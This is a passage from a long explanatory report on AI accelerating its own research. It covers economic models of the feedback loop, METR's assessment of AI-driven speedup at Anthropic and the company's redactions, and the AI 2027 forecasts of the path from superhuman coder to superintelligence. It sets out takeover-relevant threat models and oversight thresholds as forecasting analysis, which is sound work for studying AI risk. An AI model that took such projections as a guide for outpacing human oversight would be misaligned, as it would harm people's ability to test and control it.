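Those conditions describe the very long run, however, and a ceiling may be too high to matter. With equal weights, extra researchers can at most double total research effort if *σ* is 0.5, but they can multiply it by up to 16 if *σ* is 0.8 and by up to 512 if it is 0.9. A company approaching the 512-fold limit would have had an intelligence explosion long before. The compute objection therefore holds only if *σ* is well below 1, but people who make it often argue only that computing is necessary.

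### Two estimates of *σ* that can't both be right

To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The companies bought so much more computing per employee that the first estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which would mean computing and labour could easily replace each other.

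Their second estimate assumes that companies need near-frontier experiments, which have to get bigger as frontier models do, so a fixed amount of computing supports fewer of them each year. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to research computing, which suggests that they couldn't do without it. The resulting estimate of *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that additional researchers were useless without additional experiments.

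The data aren't good enough to show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

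Choosing between them depends on whether small experiments predict what will happen in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models in some cases, and that better researchers might learn to do it in more. But a method that looks useless in a small model can be very valuable in a large one. Making software more efficient doesn't solve the problem by itself, since it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models in the same proportion.

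### How strong is the loop today?

Most of the calculations above assume that AI has already taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partly automated loop of 2026 is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities and check whether the result is above 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better software

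For the first quantity, they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute increases by a factor of about 2.7, and they assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. The remaining quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

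Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. They also think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

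The conclusion that the loop is still too weak could easily be wrong, because the inputs are so uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Ho's estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every kind of improvement. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain would already exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent running AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher.

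An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would be 9% a point, but the latest gain would be about 17% a point and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain is probably rising, which makes their 9% estimate for the past two years a weaker guide to the next two.

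### Naam's weaker loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In a September 2026 post on Noahpinion, he wrote that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues implies that it would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

Most of that difference could come from how much one trusts the engineers. If AI had made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times, the formula of Cunningham and colleagues would give a loop in Naam's range. Those lower figures are plausible, since technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR has also studied the question in AI research at Anthropic.

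Naam's best evidence is OpenAI's record of how its models perform on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. They could handle tasks of about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, while Claude Mythos Preview could handle three-hour tasks at that rate on METR's tests. The models differ, and Naam accepts that the tasks do too, but a twelvefold gap is a good reason not to treat a time horizon on a benchmark as a measure of research ability.

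OpenAI's data are evidence against the claim that AI research is nearly automatic. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and about what would happen if the research were nearly automatic. A researcher who has to step in on one task in seven still saves a lot of time, and the amount of help needed could fall quickly. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that even this would cause a runaway explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

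### Weak links

AI research may have weak links, which are tasks that hold up the rest of the work, as the tasks that needed Lattice's two weak abilities did. Cunningham and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who argues that adding computing power to run AI researchers helps less and less if the supply of human researchers doesn't keep up. For instance, people might still have to choose which problems to work on because the AI lacks taste.

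Weak links can exist inside the software too. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the total would only halve, so software efficiency would double and then stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It would look just like the beginning of an intelligence explosion. The two would be easier to tell apart if companies reported which parts of their software were improving, because some parts have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

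The weak-link argument is strong as long as the difficult tasks stay difficult. But each improvement in AI may also automate a task that needed a person. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and co-authors in which automation can produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks, if it spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. Nobody has good data on which tasks would be left at the end.

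Better software is also not the same as superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. AI could therefore accelerate its own research while improving only slowly in fields where nobody can check its answers quickly. If past trends held, ten doublings of software efficiency would add about 45 points to the index, nearly three times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even with such a very large gain in test scores, AI might not improve as much in several of the fields in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

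### What 22 authors agreed on

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that the possibility of full automation in that time should be taken seriously. They see "a coherent pathway" from there to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, they say the gains from automation haven't reached the threshold for such an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting closer to it.

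They also acknowledge that the evidence on computing is mixed and that they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. A shortage of data could be another bottleneck, at least where software can't check a model's answers.

One of their calculations shows why the uncertainty about *σ* matters so much. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (text fragments about the length of a short word) a day, and an AI system produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. If an expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

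If a company now has 2,000 researchers, an AI workforce of 20 million would be 10,000 times as large. If progress depended only on labour and rose in proportion to it, software efficiency would double every 20 minutes instead of every 4.5 months. If *σ* were 0.5 and computing had half the weight, the same workforce would only double the speed of progress. Neither result is a credible forecast, and Chan and colleagues don't use the first one. They start their 17-month calculation from today's pace, and they warn that the models may not work for such large amounts of labour, because economists have tested them only on growth of a few percent a year.

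### Which assumptions cause the disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from studying different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people still do much of the work, while Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after AI had replaced them. A loop can be too weak at 80% automation and strong enough at 100%, because the remaining human tasks can hold it back. So the 9% estimate doesn't refute the 17-month calculation, which is itself no reason to think that the loop is strong today.

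People who accept full automation of AI research disagree mainly about computing power, and they can do so even when they agree about diminishing returns and how capable the AI is. Some think that experiments must grow with frontier models, so they expect a short burst of progress followed by a slowdown, even if *r* is 1.5. Others expect the acceleration to continue because they think good researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

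The models of a software explosion also hold the number of chips fixed, although the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and AI could help to design and manufacture them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that these slower loops could produce an explosion even if the software loop is too weak. Factories and power stations take years to build, so an explosion of that kind would give people more warning and lengthen the interval between AGI and superintelligence, perhaps by years.

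AI companies could settle some of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing how much progress they make. Because that would be expensive, they also propose a version in which AI supplies the extra labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their research would go with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled.

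## METR's study of AI research at Anthropic

AI companies already have some of the data that growth models need, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let outsiders look at its data. Staff from METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence before publication.

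### What METR saw and what it could publish

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave the team test scores for unreleased models and records of how efficient its training methods had become. The team also saw figures for computing power, headcount, code and spending on AI agents, as the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own test scores.

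METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what drives the speedup would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster.

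That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't check the most important parts of the argument. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to decide how far to trust METR. It helps that METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. thezvi also notes that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so its members weren't just confirming what they already believed.

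### Reading a growth rate from an index

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Indexes of this kind exist because a single benchmark has a short useful life. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%, and neither result says much about how fast models are improving. Epoch AI's method combines many benchmarks by assuming that each has a difficulty and each model has a capability. A model's expected score is then

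1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. If *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. This makes it possible to compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 that took none of the same tests, as long as models in between took some of both.

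Researchers measure the pace of progress by plotting each model's capability against a date and fitting a line, whose slope is the number of points gained per year. For unreleased models, METR could use the day most Anthropic employees got access. Otherwise, the chart would leave out a model that employees had been using for months.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the slope for its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 at about 13.6 points a year. A rate 1.9 times as high would be about 26 points a year. METR used a different period for its baseline, so these figures only illustrate the size of the change.

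The comparison also assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Suppose a company gains 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, so its progress appears to have become 1.9 times as fast. If the index exaggerates the differences between the hardest tests, and those 19 points are equivalent to only 11 of the earlier ones, then progress has barely accelerated. Researchers can't directly measure a test's true difficulty in points, so they have to make an assumption about it.

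### How firm is the doubling?

METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is distributed. Changing the assumption about difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

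| Way of analysing the scores | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Allowing for a one-off jump from a larger model | 1.4 times |

The philosopher Toby Ord raises the possibility of a one-off jump, an objection the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* He points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and a bigger run usually brings a single large gain. Anthropic's own figures somewhat support this reading. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, released after it, was only about 1 point above. A jump of 5.8 points on top of the usual 13.6 would make one year's gain look 43% larger without changing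 the pace of later years.

Scores from three newer models make a lasting change in the trend more likely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training the models between July and October and hadn't released any of them. If Mythos had been a one-time jump, later scores should have risen at the old rate from a higher level. According to Brinsa, the new scores instead made a steeper trend look more plausible. But three models in about four months are a short record. Epoch AI had a similar problem with public data. Models trained to reason before answering showed both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep, but several other curves fitted nearly as well.

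The lower figure for all developers could have two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, perhaps because rivals had tuned theirs more closely to the benchmarks. Or Anthropic may have been behind and caught up. In that case, this year's growth would be a poor guide to next year's, because a company that has caught up can no longer improve by copying its rivals.

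METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. Rodriguez reports that the hidden evidence made them take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair reply to the claim that Ord's objection refutes the study, but it doesn't give outsiders reason to be as confident as METR, since they can't tell whether the objection also applies to the hidden evidence.

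### How much of it is due to AI?

Anthropic was already increasing its training compute, and METR is confident that the company's speedup did not come from increasing it faster. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2), not twice as fast. If the true overall rate is only 1.3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 times.

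The public evidence for the 80% is thin. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, but METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so the timing is weaker evidence. Staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that claim.

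For now AI mostly assists human researchers. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although staff described early signs of autonomous work in several parts of the process. Anthropic therefore still has the partly automated loop that Cunningham and colleagues thought was too weak to sustain itself.

### The staff's twelvefold estimate

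Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number. In informal Slack polls in October, which they answered by clicking on emoji, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the result as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering, and because one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's progress.

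The difference between the two can be large. Suppose that 55% of the time needed to build a better model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other 45% is spent waiting for training runs, which take as long as before. The whole process then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. Every employee could be right about the factor of 12 while the company's progress only doubled.

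They may be wrong. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's earlier trial, in which experienced programmers took about 20% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. Benjamin Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the programmers had greatly overestimated how much those tools helped them. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who remained were probably the ones who benefited least, so the new results probably underestimate how much the newer tools help. There is no good trial of the 2026 tools to compare with the polls.

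Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar faults. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticised one for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked the company to publish the question and say how long people had spent answering it. Without the wording, readers could take "12 times as productive" to mean that an employee writes 12 times as much code, or that a year-long project now takes a month.

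Even so, the trend in these answers may be informative. In February, Anthropic's researchers put the benefit of Claude Opus 4.6 at 2 times. The later figure for Mythos Preview was 4, and by October the figure had reached 12. Exaggeration by a constant factor can't easily explain the rise. If staff always overstate the benefit threefold, the true October figure is 4, but the true February figure is 0.67, which would mean that AI was slowing them down. More likely, the exaggeration has grown, AI really has become more useful, or both.

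Code output can be measured without asking people for their opinion. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents should still have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his model, and this is a big assumption about the code, because AI can easily produce eight lines where a person would have written three.

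### Working backwards from a doubling

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts from METR's result and tries to work out how much AI must be helping. She works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version.

Capability depends on both computing power and software efficiency. If the two used to contribute equally to progress and computing power is still growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on two to three times, allowing for other causes of some of the acceleration.

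Researchers also need experiments. In the model where neither labour nor experimental computing puts a ceiling on what the other can achieve, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour if the two matter equally. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because after a year of faster research the easier discoveries have already been made.

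Her result is close to the staff's 12, but the match is only weak evidence that either figure is right. If labour had two thirds of the weight instead of half, the range before her final adjustment would be about three to five. If experiments were a hard bottleneck, no amount of labour would be enough. The calculation is more useful for showing that "twice as fast" doesn't mean "each researcher has one extra assistant".

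### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has promised to take extra precautions once its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. The difference between 1.9 and 2.0 times that rate is well within the error of any of these measurements, but it can determine whether the precautions are required.

In August, Anthropic told the public that the speedup was significant but still below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same report that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk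 of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 didn't establish a sustained doubling either. thezvi gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the figure at 1.7, and that METR said its own was higher because it included newer unreleased models. The estimates therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Anyone who measures only released models will always be a few months behind the laboratory, and that lag matters more when the pace is rising.

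Anthropic's position changed again in November as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Cotra quotes a filing in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez, however, says the company acknowledges in its latest filing that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models. McCandlish promised a report within weeks with the company's own analysis, including where it stands against its policy. That report could be more informative than METR's if Anthropic publishes the evidence it asked METR to leave out.

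### Claude "leads", and OpenAI's research intern

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude "leads", meaning it does the work from start to finish under human supervision. In September, Anthropic said the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so outsiders would need to see human checks of a sample before relying on the exact figure.

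Doing a given share of research work doesn't mean producing the same share of progress. If Claude led 26% of the work by taking over the easiest quarter, researchers would have more time but would still make all the decisions that determine how good the next model is. This would fit METR's finding that AI mostly assists. The rise from almost nothing in six months is more striking than the 26% itself, and would be the hardest part to explain if AI only helped researchers type faster.

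OpenAI, which measures something different, announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, so "intern" seems a fair word. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

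The study's records of real research tasks are the best published evidence against a rapid takeoff. Models were reliable only on tasks that take a human up to about 15 minutes. In a later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario's forecasts or an extension of METR's benchmark trend. He concludes that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

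Naam's evidence is compatible with METR's, since an assistant that needs frequent correction can still save researchers a lot of time. But his data make it harder to assume that a doubling achieved with constant human help will turn into one that needs no help. They are also a reason to take seriously METR's first caveat, that the index mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI's.

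METR lists caveats in both directions. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make present growth look faster than it is. But some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated new models' effects on the world. Rodriguez cites mathematics, where test scores haven't accelerated much although models have begun to solve famous problems.

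### One doubling, or a rate that keeps rising

According to METR's study, in the year to October 2026 Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in about two years at the old pace. This is consistent with several very different futures. The table shows progress since October 2025, measured in years at the old pace.

| Date | Rate falls back to normal | Rate stays at twice normal | Rate doubles every year | Each two years' worth takes half as long as the last |
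| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| July 2027 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 |
| October 2027 | 3 | 4 | 6 | No limit |
| October 2028 | 4 | 6 | 14 | |

METR's measurement ends at roughly the first row, which is the same in every column. If the rate stays at twice normal, a technology once due in ten years arrives in five, which is a large change but leaves time to react. In the right-hand column, the second two years' worth of progress takes six months, the third takes three months and the fourth takes six weeks. No laboratory could keep up this acceleration indefinitely, but even the first few steps would leave very little time to test one model before it was helping to build the next.

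Cotra argues that research can stay at twice its old pace only if AI's contribution keeps growing, because faster research uses up easy discoveries faster and the number of human researchers grows only at about its old rate. A steady rate therefore shouldn't be treated as the default. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power, experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident that it has found them all.

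Six more months of index scores would make it much clearer whether progress is still faster than before. Between October 2026 and April 2027, Anthropic's best score should rise by about 7 points if progress returns to its old rate of 13.6 points a year, by about 14 if it stays at double that rate, and by about 27 if it doubles again. These differences are large enough to detect if the scores include unreleased models and the tests are hard enough for them. One exceptional model wouldn't settle the question, since it could be another jump like the one Ord suspects.

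Faster growth would show that AI was driving a feedback loop only if other inputs hadn't risen too. To check this, Anthropic would have to report its computing power and staff numbers over the same months, especially if a share sale gives it a lot of money to spend on both. A randomised trial like the one Cunningham and colleagues proposed, in which some projects get less AI help, would give a better estimate of AI's contribution than the 80% guess.

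The most direct sign that the rate keeps rising would be if each new Claude model made important improvements to the main stages of training, without human direction, more often than the last. OpenAI could look for the same sign in its records of real tasks by checking whether people intervene less often as the tasks get longer. Public discoveries could also help, because no company can redact them, and METR researchers have already examined whether those in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms are arriving faster.

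## Forecasts of the time between AGI and superintelligence

Published forecasts of the interval between AGI and superintelligence run from a few months to several decades. The best-known short forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds a superintelligence before the end of 2027. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and they doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. Most surveyed AI researchers fell between these two positions.

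### Milestones and dates in "AI 2027"

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the numbers behind the story. They assume a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, then estimate how long each later step would take if the company's computing power for training did not increase.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Median date | Research multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
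| Superhuman coder | All the coding that the company's best engineer can do | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Everything the best AI researcher can do | July 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | November 2027 | 250 |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best person | April 2028 | 2,000 |

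The coder and the researchers must also finish tasks 30 times as fast as a top human, and the company must be able to run 30 times as many of them as it has human researchers. "Vastly better" means roughly that the machine's lead over the best professional is twice the best professional's lead over the median one, measured in doublings. If the best professional's work is worth four times the median professional's (two doublings), a superintelligence's work must be worth 16 times the best professional's (four doublings).

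The multiplier is the speed of software progress with AI's help divided by its speed without that help. At a multiplier of 25, two years of ordinary progress takes about a month.

None of these milestones is called AGI, but the superhuman AI researcher is probably the closest. In the story, superintelligence arrives nine months after that milestone and about a year after the coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland are much less certain than the story might suggest. Their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so it includes both an interval of three months and one of more than 70 years.

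### How they estimated the gaps

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first asked how long human researchers would need without help from AI. Their median estimate for the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher is four years, with a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the researcher's job. The human researchers might only have to build new training exercises, or they might have to solve a scientific problem, such as how to make AI learn from less data.

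Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the next step, from an AI that matches the company's best researcher to a superintelligent AI researcher, by assuming that each doubling of all the research ever done improves AI researchers by a fixed factor. They suppose that it takes ten years' worth of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to match its best, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5. They place the superintelligent researcher twice as far above the best as the best is above the median, so the total must grow by 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years of human work. If going from median to best had taken ten years instead of five, the same method would give 60. For the last step, to superintelligence, their median is 95 years of human work and their 80% range is 2.4 years to a million.

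They then allowed for AI's help. If the multiplier rises exponentially from *a* to *b* as the work proceeds, a step that would take humans *W* years takes

*W* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*)

years. With *W* = 19, *a* = 25 and *b* = 250, the answer is 0.3 years, which matches the median from their simulation. Across all the steps, 118 years of human research would take about ten months. The table uses the same 118 years but stops the multiplier from rising at different points.

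| Highest multiplier | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 10 months |
| 250 | 13 months |
| 25 | 5 years |
| 5 | 24 years |

Halving every multiplier would only double the interval, to about 20 months. The forecast depends much more on whether research keeps getting faster after AI has taken over all of it.

### Where the multipliers come from

To estimate the coder's multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways in which fast, cheap coding would help. A company could concentrate its chips on its most important project, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they ruined a result. The two forecasters guessed how much each of these would help, multiplied the guesses to get 5.8, and lowered that to 5.

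The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for a superhuman researcher, which they thought was too high. They preferred a calculation that starts with every employee working 30 times as fast. Each employee would then have a thirtieth of the usual computing power per hour of thought. They guessed this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22% of normal, so the company would progress about seven times as fast overall. They then raised this figure to account for having more workers, all as good as the best, and lowered it because the copies would think alike, which gave a multiplier of 26. An estimate based on an earlier survey of AI company staff came to 24.

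The 26 and the 24 agree partly because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for better researchers. That factor came from eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company in which everyone was as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as one in which everyone was as good as its median researcher. The 22% came partly from a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers.

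Kokotajlo and Lifland got from 25 to 250 by extending the difference between people beyond the human range. The friends' answers implied that better choice of experiments alone would make the all-best company about 3.25 times as fast as the all-median one. A superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, which multiplies the speed by 3.25², or about 10. This is the weakest part of the forecast, because nobody has observed whether a mind well above the best human would gain as much from each further step. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the best researchers don't seem to be bunched near an upper limit, and that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. Those are good reasons to expect that some improvement beyond the human level is possible, but they don't support a factor of ten in particular.

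Their emphasis on choosing experiments does answer a simple version of the bottleneck objection, which holds that if half of researchers' time goes on work AI can't speed up, progress can at most double. An AI that picked experiments three times as informative could triple what the company learned from the same amount of work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers imply returns to research of about 4, well above the 1.2 they attribute to Tom Davidson's more recent work. In the simple loop from the growth models, each doubling would take 41% less time than the last with returns of 4, but only 11% less with returns of 1.2. They think Davidson's method misses abilities that older algorithms could not reach with any amount of computing, just as Magnus Carlsen could study chess for a billion years and still lose to the best programs. They may be right, but the effect of such abilities is hard to measure.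 In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

They also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Four of them gave a combined estimate of 0.55 years for the step from coder to researcher, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. Three gave one year for the step to a superintelligent researcher, also compared with 0.3. Their estimates are about two or three times as long, but still very fast.

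### The argument over the starting date

The main published criticism concerns when the superhuman coder would arrive. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave a substantial chance that it would arrive by 2027. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist writing as titotal (2025) objected to how the forecast extended METR's time horizons. titotal thought there was no good justification for the forecast's superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before.

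Such a curve can produce an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. The horizon then becomes infinite on the same day whether it started at one minute or one hour. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after ten years, so a small change in an assumption nobody can measure well moves the date by five years.

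One reasonable argument for some acceleration is that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. Later doublings in project length may therefore be easier than earlier ones, though this argument isn't enough to estimate how much easier.

Lifland revised the model after criticism, and titotal thought the new version answered some, but not most, of the objections. Lifland replied that the model was still the "least bad" one available and that publishing it let others see and improve on its reasoning. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a blogger's response, added that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Lifland's defence justifies publishing the model, but the least bad model can still be too weak to support a forecast of a particular year.

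If titotal is right, the date of the superhuman coder is much less certain, but the time from then to superintelligence could still be short. If the superhuman coder arrived in 2035 and every other number in *Takeoff Forecast* stayed the same, superintelligence would follow in 2036.

### How the forecast has changed

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's earlier models had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

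Early in 2026, the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028.

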